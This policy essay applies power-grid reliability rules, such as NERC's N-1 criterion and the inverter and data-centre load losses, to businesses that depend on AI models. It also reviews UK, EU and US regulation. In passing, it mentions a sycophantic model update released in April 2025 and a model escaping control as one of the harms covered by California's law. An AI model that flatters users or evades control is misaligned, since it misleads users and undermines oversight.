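Two models count as one item on the list if they share weights, a cloud region or a data centre, just as two power lines on the same towers count as one event. A company can apply this rule only if its providers disclose what they run on.

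The fourth contingency is stricter than its counterpart on the grid, where planners only have to study a design flaw that closes several plants. It is stricter partly because models from different companies often share weaknesses, as the experiments on adversarial inputs showed, so one vulnerability could plausibly affect both the main model and the backup. Many services could also meet the requirement fairly cheaply by keeping people who still know how to do the urgent part of the work. It would be much harder to meet for a service that no group of people could run by hand.

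NERC also forbids planners to count on customers' equipment disconnecting itself during a fault, even though this would reduce the load on the grid. Similarly, a company shouldn't assume that frustrated customers will hang up and reduce the load on its service.

An N-1 rule is easier to test for AI-dependent services than for power grids. Grid planners rely on simulation because they can't cut off a city to see what happens. A company can switch off its main model for an hour, with staff standing by to switch it back on. This is much better evidence of whether the service can run without that model than a contract or a provider's average availability.

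The grid's time limit for restoring protection against another failure is harder to apply to AI services. Once a company has switched to its backup model, it has no other backup. Grid operators get minutes or a couple of hours to restore their protection, but a company would need days to test a third model. A week seems a realistic limit, with staff ready to do the work by hand if the backup fails before then.

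Restoring a failed model can pose the same problem as a black start, in which a power grid must restart without outside power. If the provider's engineers write most of their code with that model, they need another way to repair it. Customers should check that their emergency instructions aren't stored in an assistant that runs on the failed model. When the model returns, the provider should readmit customers in groups, because a rush of retries can keep a service overloaded.

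### A bank's help desk without its model

Suppose a bank's help desk is open 12 hours a day and receives an average of 1,000 requests an hour. A model resolves 750 of them without an employee, and 60 employees handle the rest. The figures below are invented, and the times are for an employee working without the model.

| Type of request | Requests per hour | Minutes each | Staff minutes per hour |
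|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cards and suspected fraud | 80 | 15 | 1,200 |
| Failed payments | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Disputes and loans | 200 | 12 | 2,400 |
| Balances and simple questions | 600 | 4 | 2,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 7,200 |

If each employee can spend 50 minutes of every hour on requests, the desk has 3,000 staff minutes an hour. On a normal day it uses 2,400 of them. When the model goes down, staff can do only

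3,000 / 7,200 ≈ 42%

of the work, so the bank has to drop some of it. Balances and simple questions should go first, because most customers can find the answers in the bank's app. Fraud and failed payments then take 2,400 minutes, which leaves 600 minutes, or enough for 50 of the 200 disputes and loan requests. The other 150 join a queue.

When the model returns, staff have 600 spare minutes an hour again and can clear 50 queued requests in that time. Each hour of outage therefore takes three hours to work off. If the bank promises an answer within two working days, or 24 opening hours, it can manage without the model for

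24 / 3 = 8 hours

At average volume, the bank just meets the first contingency on the list. But NERC requires planners to test peak demand, and the bank would fail that test if its busiest hour brought 1,500 requests in the same proportions. Fraud and failed payments alone would take 3,600 minutes of staff time, 600 more than the bank has. It would need 72 people instead of 60. The bank could train 12 branch employees to join the desk during an outage, much as a grid operator pays for a generator that rarely runs.

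Working by hand is not enough if a provider is unavailable for four weeks, so the bank needs a second model with enough capacity agreed in advance. If each request takes six calls to the model, the bank needs 9,000 calls in its busiest hour, or 150 a minute. The backup in the *FailureAtlas* simulation accepted 15 a minute, a tenth of that.

For a silent change, suppose an update raises the model's error rate from its usual 2% to 5%. Every day, the bank tests the model on a new sample of 200 past requests with known answers, and raises an alarm if it gets nine or more wrong. The old model would trigger a false alarm about once in 50 days. The updated model would have a 67% chance of triggering the alarm on the first day and an 89% chance of doing so within two days. The model settles 9,000 requests a day, so the update causes 270 extra mistakes a day, or about 400 on average before the alarm.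 The bank must then find the affected customers, which it can do only if it has kept the conversations.

If a vulnerability disables both models, the bank would have to work by hand again, perhaps for much longer than eight hours. Even at average volume, it would need 96 people to keep up with urgent requests, disputes and loans. With only 60, it would have to tell customers that disputes will take weeks.

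This plan would fail under the grid's rules because it drops most customers' requests after a single loss. That standard would be too strict for a help desk, where customers who can't ask about a balance can look it up. But the bank should have to say who loses service and for how long. Similarly, before planners may use the 75-megawatt exception, NERC asks them to estimate how many customers would lose power, of what type, how often and for how long, and the effect on health and safety.

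### The solar plants that switched themselves off

Planners using an N-1 rule consider failures one at a time, so they can miss a weakness that makes dozens of separate installations respond the same way to the same small disturbance.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California short-circuited a high-voltage line. Protective equipment correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds without disconnecting any solar plants from the grid. But solar plants over a wide area still reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

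The cause was in their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage, and some inverters incorrectly measured this as a drop in the grid's frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below 59.867. These inverters shut down within 10 milliseconds and waited about five minutes before restarting, which removed about 700 megawatts. About 450 more megawatts were lost because many inverters paused whenever the voltage fell below 90% of normal.

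A reliability standard had helped cause the larger loss. NERC's table of frequency limits listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz, which meant that a plant was allowed to disconnect at that frequency, but manufacturers read it as a requirement.

Having many suppliers did not prevent the loss. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) covered 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers. Most installed inverters shared the setting that made them pause at low voltage. But diversity may have limited the damage, because tests that replayed the recorded fault traced the false frequency reading to one inverter model.

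Once engineers knew what to look for, they found that inverter losses like this had happened before anyone planned for them and kept happening. NERC's report lists 11 such events by May 2017. Simulations showed that a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to voltages low enough to make them pause, six times the loss in August 2016.

ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* recounts that the manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they shut down, and that NERC sent the industry an alert about inverter settings. Low voltage was harder to fix. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement before they could keep running through it. In May 2021, after another correctly cleared fault, Texas lost more than 1,100 megawatts of solar power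 at plants up to 200 miles from the fault, in what NERC (2021) called the Odessa Disturbance.

### The data centres that left together

The same problem then appeared among the grid's customers. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device on a power line failed in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The loss involved about 60 load points (places where customers draw power) at 25 to 30 substations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026).

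The data centres had disconnected themselves, without any action by a utility. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, many had a protection scheme that counted voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, a data centre switched to its own backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

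Each data centre had worked as its owner intended, and its computers kept running. But the grid was at risk because a sudden fall in demand raises frequency and voltage. Grid planners had prepared for losing large generators but not for losing so many customers at once. The planning standard lists the loss of a large load only among extreme events.

AI applications could behave the same way. Many use a circuit breaker that switches to a backup model after a set number of failed calls. If thousands of applications copied the same default setting from a popular gateway, a few seconds of errors at one provider could send them all to the same backup at once, even though the first provider had recovered. Each company's failover test would have passed. Varying the thresholds and moving a few calls at a time would reduce the risk with very little effort.

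Demand from Virginia's data centres fell by about 1,500 megawatts again on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026, it fell by about 3,800 megawatts after a conductor came loose from a line whose bolts were not correctly tightened. This was the largest event of its kind to date for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states. PJM reduced generation and was back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the rules allow.

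This time demand fell in two waves, first by 2,970 megawatts and then by another 1,099 about a minute later. The total is lower than their sum, perhaps because some demand had already returned. According to PJM, the first drop in demand raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more data centres to disconnect. If so, a common-mode failure had started a small cascade, in which every 100 megawatts of lost demand led to the loss of another 37. But the utility Dominion's timeline, which accompanies Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, also shows two last attempts to restore the broken line, 10 and 15 seconds before the second wave, so new voltage dips may have been part of the cause.

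Regulators had been working on the problem for two years by then. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) dates its task force on large loads to August 2024, a month after the first event. NERC (2026) later reviewed similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines. Mughees and colleagues report that the Texas grid operator had identified 26 cases between January 2023 and September 2025 in which such sites dropped more than 100 megawatts.

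On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by 31 December for "computational loads", meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Under the August drafts, sites of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection would have to register. Grid companies would have to set connection requirements and collect data on how these sites disconnect, ride through disturbances and recover. This first phase doesn't require data centres to stay connected during a brief voltage dip. Wharton expected that rule in 2027, three years after the first event and after the largest loss had grown two and a half times.

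Collecting data first is slow but makes sense, because planners can't simulate equipment whose settings they don't know. Similarly, a customer choosing a backup model can test how the model answers, but can't find out how the provider's load balancers and safety systems would behave during a surge in traffic.

### Where the comparison breaks

Grid planners can calculate where power will go when a line fails, but nobody can yet do the same for calls to AI models when a provider fails. Where those calls go depends on which backup each customer has chosen, how its software retries and what limits each provider sets, and most of this is private. The formula for spare capacity gives the total the surviving providers need, but nobody outside those companies can check whether they have it. A single bank could therefore run an N-1 test now, but a test of the whole market would be largely guesswork.

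The data-centre events show that models of the grid have a similar gap wherever software controls how equipment responds. As inverters, batteries and data centres make up more of the grid, it may come to resemble AI services in this respect.

PJM could respond within minutes in July 2026 because it had authority over generation across its region. No one had the authority to make OpenAI reserve capacity for Anthropic's customers on 3 September. Neighbouring grid planners must coordinate their lists of contingencies and send each other their results within 90 days of completing them. AI providers that rent computers at the same site have no such duty and may regard the information as a trade secret.

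A grid also changes slowly. NERC lets planners reuse a study for up to five years if nothing material has changed. AI providers retire models after roughly a year and change them more often than that, and each change could invalidate earlier tests of the model as a backup. A bank with two models that each change four times a year would have to repeat its tests eight times a year. It could automate most of the daily questions, but not the drills with staff.

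The hardest difference is in detection. Instruments show a tripped line almost at once, though they can miss things. In the Blue Cut fire, the utility took readings about every four seconds and may have missed part of the loss. A model that has begun to give worse advice still answers every call, so a company may not know that its main component has failed. A deadline that starts when somebody notices would do little to limit the harm. It would have to start when the model's behaviour changed, which the company may be able to establish only later, by reviewing saved answers.

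## Which existing rules cover dependence on shared models?

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared technology suppliers, partly because a bank that can't make payments soon causes trouble for other banks. In Britain and the European Union, they can now oversee some suppliers directly, as well as the banks that buy from them. AI laws also bind developers, but they mostly deal with dangerous models and barely cover what happens when a model becomes unavailable.

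### Britain's critical third parties

Since 2023, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has allowed the British Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It has to consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what types of financial firms use them.

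These two factors resemble the Financial Stability Board's tests of criticality and concentration. The Act doesn't list the board's third test, substitutability, though the Treasury could still consider it. Market share isn't listed either, so a small AI provider could qualify if most banks relied on its model.

The Bank of England (2024) set out a designated supplier's duties in rules that match those of the other two regulators. The supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service whose failure could threaten the financial system. It must regularly test whether it could stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This requirement is much looser than the N-1 criterion. Grid planners must simulate every type of loss on a standard list, whereas a cloud company chooses its own scenarios and limit. The rules require both to be "appropriate", which gives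 the regulators grounds to object.

The reporting duties are more specific. After a serious disruption, the supplier must tell regulators and affected customers as soon as practicable what happened, what caused it (if known) and when it expects to recover. A final report must cover the root causes, the planned repairs and the chance of a recurrence. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had been critical third parties whose services banks depended on, they would have had to tell those banks what they knew about the causes of the 3 September outages.

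Other deadlines run from the date of designation. The supplier must send the regulators a first assessment of its own compliance within three months, and another every year. Within 12 months it must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each critical service, write a playbook for handling incidents, and rehearse the playbook with a representative sample of its customers. It must repeat the rehearsal at least every two years.

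### Nine suppliers and no AI specialist

The FCA and the other regulators have overseen the first four critical third parties since 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Form3 runs its payments service on several cloud providers at once, which is closer to N-1 than anything the rules require.

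None of the nine companies is a specialist AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only the services that could threaten the financial system. The Treasury's announcements name companies but not services, so it isn't clear whether the models sold through Bedrock or Vertex AI fall under the regime.

If they do, the rules could reach AI developers indirectly. A critical third party must take reasonable steps to ensure that its essential subcontractors cooperate with regulators and give them relevant information. If Bedrock counted as a critical service because many banks used Claude through it, Anthropic would probably be an essential subcontractor, and Amazon would have to take reasonable steps to ensure its cooperation. A bank that contracted directly with Anthropic would not get this protection, even though it depended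 on the same weights.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee welcomed the July designations but said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI.

Waiting to designate an AI developer is defensible for now, because one might not yet meet the legal test. British financial firms rated few of their uses of foundation models as highly material in 2024, and hardly any gave AI agents much autonomy in 2026. But oversight takes a long time to build. Parliament created these powers in 2023, and the first four suppliers have until July 2027 to hold their first rehearsals. A new designation would take effect faster because the rules now exist, but the developer would still have a year to produce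 a map and a playbook, and banks could come to depend on its model sooner than that.

The regulators can order a critical third party to do something or to stop, criticise it publicly, or ban it from serving financial firms. This part of the Act does not include fines among its disciplinary measures. A ban is the strongest measure, but it is hard to use against the most important suppliers. It is lawful only if it would not threaten financial stability, and the Treasury designated the supplier because losing it could do so. The regulators are still working out how to recover the cost of oversight and are consulting on this until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

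### What banks must do for themselves

A bank remains responsible for its suppliers even if they are designated. British rules require banks, insurers and many other financial firms to list their important business services and map what each one depends on. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it could accept before the harm became intolerable, and show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. These duties probably matter more for AI than designation does at present, because they already apply to AI from outside suppliers. Wraight reported that the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found such AI in 53% of high-materiality systems.

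The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) warns that the financial system may not be resilient even if individual firms are, and that a supplier's interests may differ from its customers'.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology. Article 28 requires a financial firm to have an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover both a decline in the service's quality and the supplier's failure. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan.

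An exit plan differs from failover, however, because it may allow months for an orderly move. A bank with an excellent plan could still have lost its model for three hours on 3 September. The plan would have been more useful during the June withdrawal, but only if the bank could have carried it out within days.

Article 29 deals with concentration. Before a firm signs a contract for a service of this kind, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already relies on that supplier, or on closely connected ones, for other critical services. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. A bank that keeps its accounts on Amazon's cloud and wants to use Claude through Bedrock for fraud checks would have to recognise that one failure at Amazon could stop both. It could still sign the contract, because DORA sets no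 limit on how much a firm may depend on one supplier.

Article 12 of DORA explicitly requires all but the smallest firms to keep redundant technology capacity adequate for their needs. This is the closest any of these rules comes to the grid's reserves, but each firm decides how much it needs. Article 12 doesn't require a second model or provider, and a strategy of using several suppliers is optional under DORA. Spare servers or an older, rules-based fraud program might be enough.

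DORA also puts some suppliers under direct oversight. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026) reports that European authorities designated 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services. As in Britain, no specialist AI developer was among them. DORA's designation criteria include how easily a supplier can be replaced, so a developer would be less likely to qualify if banks could replace its model in a day than if it would take them a year.

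A lead overseer inspects each of these suppliers and makes recommendations. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, every day for up to six months. For a company with $73 billion a year in revenue, that would be up to $2 million a day, or about $360 million over six months. The fine doesn't apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspectors but rejects the recommendations. In that case, as a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the service, but they must give the banks time to carry out their exit plans.

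Guidance for the rest of the world is softer. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, one covers outside suppliers of AI, including concentration and business continuity. Another calls for monitoring how well a model performs after the firm starts using it, and a third for including AI failures in technology tests and exercises. The board consulted on the practices until 22 July. They are voluntary, and the board doesn't intend them as an international standard, but Linklaters expects that supervisors could use them to judge whether firms comply with binding rules.

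### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

In finance, systemic risk means the danger that a disruption will destabilise the whole financial system. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to products built on those models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number at six times the model's parameters (its weights) times the tokens in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

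6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just below the threshold, whether one bank uses the model or every bank does. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may then consider the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Designation wouldn't guarantee those users a working model, though. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. None of these duties requires the provider to keep the model running. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a three-hour outage would rarely qualify unless somebody died or suffered serious harm. Protection against cyberattacks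 wouldn't have helped when construction work damaged a transmission line in Memphis.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* concludes that the Act currently counts a risk as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Customers' dependence on a provider usually fails that test, because an old model built into thousands of companies' products can do as much damage by failing as a new one. The paper criticises this restriction and points out that a model could lose its systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it, even if people use it exactly as before. The EU's code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, names four specific risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider can identify others, but outages aren't on the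 list.

The Act comes closest to requiring redundancy in Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. The duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the credit-scoring system, even if it runs on another company's model. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for this group of systems until December 2027.

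The AI Act can itself cause a loss of service. The Commission may require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, and the Act doesn't guarantee customers a transition period. Before British regulators ban a critical third party, they must satisfy themselves that the ban won't threaten financial stability, but the AI Act contains no such condition.

### California and New York

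California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a model that dispatched ambulances went offline and 60 people died, the incident wouldn't count, because the model had done none of these things.

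New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. That might eventually help New York connect AI oversight with bank supervision, but the law is about catastrophic harm. Neither New York nor California requires a developer to keep a model available, hold spare capacity or warn customers before withdrawing it.

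### Do the rules miss the ways AI fails?

*The AI Resilience Gap* argues that AI law deals with whether a system is safe, fair and accurate, while resilience rules deal with whether a service can survive losing a part. A bank could therefore comply with every AI law and still be unable to work without its model. The texts of the rules support this distinction, with Article 15 of the AI Act as a partial exception. The paper also claims that the teams responsible for AI and for resilience rarely share their records. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures.

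Its second claim is that resilience rules were not designed to detect AI's most important type of failure, a gradual decline in quality. Its example is a lender that starts serving a new group of customers. The credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but less and less accurately. If the lender's limit is a number of hours offline, this decline never breaches it.

Here the rules are broader than the paper suggests. For a critical third party, the British definition of disruption includes a decline in quality and a service "not performing as intended". A British bank must state its impact tolerance as a length of time and in any other relevant measure. The bank help desk in the earlier example could set a limit of 500 extra mistakes after a faulty update. Such an update caused 270 extra mistakes a day, so the bank would exceed its limit before the end of the second day.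 Its daily test had an 89% chance of detecting the fault by then, so there is at least an 11% chance that the bank would breach its tolerance without knowing.

The main weakness is detection, which the paper partly acknowledges. It recommends that firms regularly test a model on questions with known answers, but says monitoring is much harder when a firm uses the model through an API and the version can change without notice.

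The British supplier rules would have required Anthropic to report the bugs of August 2025 if they amounted to a "serious disruption", a term the rules don't define. The worst bug affected very few calls at first, and Anthropic took weeks to recognise the problem. The rules also require a supplier to assess, test and approve every change to a critical service in advance. OpenAI had tested and approved its sycophantic update of April 2025, so it might well have complied and still released the same model.

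The June withdrawal would have made the rule on ending a service hard to meet. A critical third party must have measures for ending a service in an orderly way, whatever the reason, and for transferring it to someone else where possible. Anthropic had only hours to comply with the government's order, and no other company could simply take over Fable 5, so the bank's own fallback would have mattered far more than Anthropic's measures.

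*The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a written fallback plan is worthless unless the firm also keeps the people and tools to carry it out. If a bank replaces its rules-based program for spotting suspicious payments with a model and then deletes the old program, for example, it has no working fallback, even if its records still list one. British and EU rules already require tests that ought to expose this problem, provided the bank switches the model off during the test rather than only discussing what it would do.

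A larger omission is the weaknesses that rival models share, since none of these rules requires anyone to measure correlated errors. The Treasury designates suppliers one at a time, and DORA's concentration assessment covers a single supplier or several closely connected ones. A bank that uses models from two unrelated developers would look well diversified under both, even if the models made many of the same mistakes.

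### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | Failures it covers | Does it require redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers, none a specialist AI developer | Outages, lower quality and services that don't work as intended | No fixed amount; the supplier tests itself against its own limit |
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers and many other financial firms | Disruption to important services | No fixed amount; the firm must stay within its own limit |
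| DORA, rules for firms | EU financial firms | Technology failures, including a supplier's failure or declining quality | Yes, but not a second supplier |
| DORA, supplier oversight | 19 suppliers designated in November 2025, none a specialist AI developer | Risks that a supplier's technology poses to financial firms | No; overseers can recommend it |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Nobody | Poor performance, concentration and loss of a supplier | No |
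| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers of the most advanced models | Dangerous capabilities, serious incidents and cyberattacks | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the systems' providers, probably from December 2027 | Errors and faults in the system | No; it mentions backups as one option |
| California's frontier AI law | Mainly large developers | Catastrophic harm from a few kinds of model behaviour | No |
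| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No |

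## Could binding standards like the grid's work for AI models?

For almost 40 years, US power companies had detailed reliability standards that nobody could force them to follow. AI providers don't seem to have even a voluntary shared standard for keeping a model available. Since 2024, policy analysts, AI companies and the US Treasury Secretary have backed the idea of an industry body that would write binding rules for AI under government supervision, as one has done for the power grid since 2006.

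### From peer pressure to law

After a major 1965 blackout in the Northeast, Congress considered a bill to expand federal authority over grid reliability. According to Macey, Welton and Wiseman, in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, power companies opposed it, arguing that they had more expertise and could be their own critics. In 1968 they founded NERC, which wrote voluntary standards and relied on companies to hold each other to them.

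That arrangement suited an industry of regional monopolies. A fault at one company could black out its neighbours, so they had good reason to monitor it. Each company could also recover the cost of reliability through its customers' bills. In the 1990s, Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened the industry to competition. A power producer that spent more on reliability than its rivals now risked losing sales to them. By 1998, a NERC panel and a federal task force had both concluded that the standards had to become compulsory.

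NERC and a coalition of industry groups agreed on the text of a law in February 1999, but no bill containing it had passed by the time of the 2003 blackout. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), Congress put the 1999 text into the Energy Policy Act of 2005 almost word for word. First and Faugust are lawyers at FERC, so they are describing a system they help to run. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in July 2006 and approved its first 83 binding standards in 2007. That was more than three years after the blackout, even though the law was already drafted and NERC had voluntary standards to build on.

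### From a draft to a fine

A grid standard now goes through these steps:

1. Any member of NERC can request a standard. A committee of elected industry representatives decides whether to take it up and oversees the drafting.
2. Power companies, electricity brokers, customers and government bodies vote on the draft. It needs two-thirds of the vote, and NERC weights the votes by industry segment.
3. NERC's board approves or rejects the draft but can't change it.
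4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. Approval makes it binding on every type of company that the standard lists.
5. Six regional organisations check compliance through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports.
6. If a company breaks the standard, it usually agrees a settlement with the regional organisation. NERC files any penalty with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless the company or FERC asks for a review.

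In 2025 the maximum penalty was $1,584,648 per violation per day, so one violation lasting 30 days could cost about $47.5 million. For a company with $73 billion a year in revenue, the daily maximum is about 0.8% of daily revenue, slightly less than the maximum fine on a technology supplier under DORA. Actual penalties must reflect how serious the violation was and how quickly the company tried to fix it. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, one of the larger penalties, after a blackout in 2008.

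FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a specific problem and set a deadline, but it can't write or edit the text. It often approves a standard and orders improvements at the same time, as it did with 56 of the first 83. Between January 2007 and March 2016, it issued 819 such instructions. But by 2025, it had sent back only three new or revised standards.

This division of labour worked slowly. In 2007 NERC estimated that it could develop most standards within 12 months, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years it had responded to only about 15% of FERC's instructions on the first set of standards. FERC also worried that companies could vote down a standard it had ordered, so it made NERC change its procedures. Since 2011 NERC's board has been able to call a second vote with a lower threshold of 60%, or have its staff prepare a draft.

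The board first used these powers in 2024, for a standard to keep solar plants and similar equipment running through brief disturbances. The draft had failed several ballots because companies disagreed about exceptions for existing equipment. It passed after a conference and some changes, eight years after the Blue Cut fire had revealed the problem.

Enforcement also developed a backlog. At first, NERC documented trivial violations as thoroughly as serious ones. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and by 2010 about 3,000 possible violations were still open. NERC now records many minor violations without a penalty if the company fixes them. FERC accepted this approach, but in 2017 and 2022 it refused to let NERC hide some of these cases from the public or stop reporting them to FERC.

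### Did binding standards prevent blackouts?

Counts of major grid disruptions are poor evidence of whether the binding standards work. Klass, Macey and colleagues report in *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* that major disruptions rose from fewer than two dozen in 2000 to more than 180 in 2020. But severe weather caused at least eight in ten of the most severe disruptions between 2009 and 2014, and NERC's standards don't cover the local lines where most outages happen. More complete reporting may account for part of the increase. The upward trend also began before the standards became binding. The paper cites a tenfold rise between the mid-1980s and 2012, and the standards were not binding for most of that period.

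It is more informative to look at one cause that a standard targeted. Overgrown trees had contributed to several major blackouts in the decade up to 2003, and a binding standard now requires owners of transmission lines to control them. Trees have still touched lines since then, but no contact has set off a cascade. The worst, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. If tree-related cascades had continued at a rate of two a decade, the chance of going from 2007 to 2025 without one would have been

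*e*^(−0.2 × 18) ≈ 0.03

so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The standard may not deserve all the credit, though, because the 2003 blackout gave companies plenty of reason to trim their trees anyway. First and Faugust themselves leave open whether the rarity of cascades since 2005 is due to the standards or "sheer luck". Two large ones did happen, in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011. Neither involved trees, but in both cases operators didn't know enough about the state of their own systems, which had also been a problem in 2003.

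The grid's history with cold weather allows a rough comparison between voluntary and binding rules. After a freeze disrupted the grid in 2011, NERC began work on a standard, then dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority. It issued guidelines and held training seminars instead. As of 2019, a third of the power plant owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021, another freeze led to the largest controlled load shedding in US history, and the storm killed at least 246 people in Texas. FERC did not approve the first binding cold-weather standards until that August.

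Nobody can show that an earlier standard would have prevented the disaster. Natural gas supplies also failed, and NERC has no authority over gas wells. But the survey is good evidence that many companies will ignore sensible advice for years if they don't have to follow it.

### Who should write the rules?

Macey and colleagues think NERC has been reasonably successful overall, but that the power industry should no longer write its own reliability rules. Self-regulation tends to work when insiders know much more than outsiders, when companies have reasons to police each other, and when their interests match the public's. They argue that only the first condition still holds for the grid. Many new standards concern solar, wind and batteries, which compete with the older power plants that large utilities own.

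Those utilities have an advantage when NERC votes. It sorts voters into ten segments, and a utility that owns lines and power plants and also serves customers can vote in at least three of them. In 2023, five segments had more than ten voters each and carried full weight. The other five, which include customers and government bodies, had only 26 voters between them, and NERC reduces the weight of such small segments. If each of those 26 voters counts for a tenth of a segment, the total is

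5 + 26 × 0.1 = 7.6 segments

Opponents can block a standard with just over a third of that, or about 2.53 segments. Winning 85% of the vote in three full segments would be enough. All the customers and government bodies together would have 1.1 segments. Solar and wind companies also vote in one of the utilities' three segments, so the utilities can't always count on 85%, but a standard they dislike might still stall.

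The best defence of the arrangement is that the industry has the expertise. Utility engineers work with the equipment every day, and FERC has trouble matching companies' salaries. Even these critics want to keep NERC as a technical body.

They also think that FERC has to defer too much to NERC, because the law tells it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. That seems a little overstated. According to First and Faugust, FERC has never taken this to mean that it should presume a standard is adequate. FERC has also been active, issuing 819 instructions in about nine years. The main weakness is that each instruction sends the drafting back to the same voters. Klass and colleagues would, at a minimum, let FERC modify a proposed standard itself, which would fix this without losing the engineers' advice.

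AI developers have a similar advantage in expertise, but their incentives differ. Rick Sergel, a former president of NERC, defended self-regulation by arguing that the grid is only as strong as its weakest link, so every company wants its neighbours to be reliable. OpenAI doesn't obviously lose anything when Claude is down, and it may gain customers. AI companies have a stronger shared interest in preventing a catastrophe, because one terrible accident could turn the public against all of them. Self-regulation might therefore work better for managing the risks from dangerous capabilities than for preventing outages.

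### Proposals for an AI standards body

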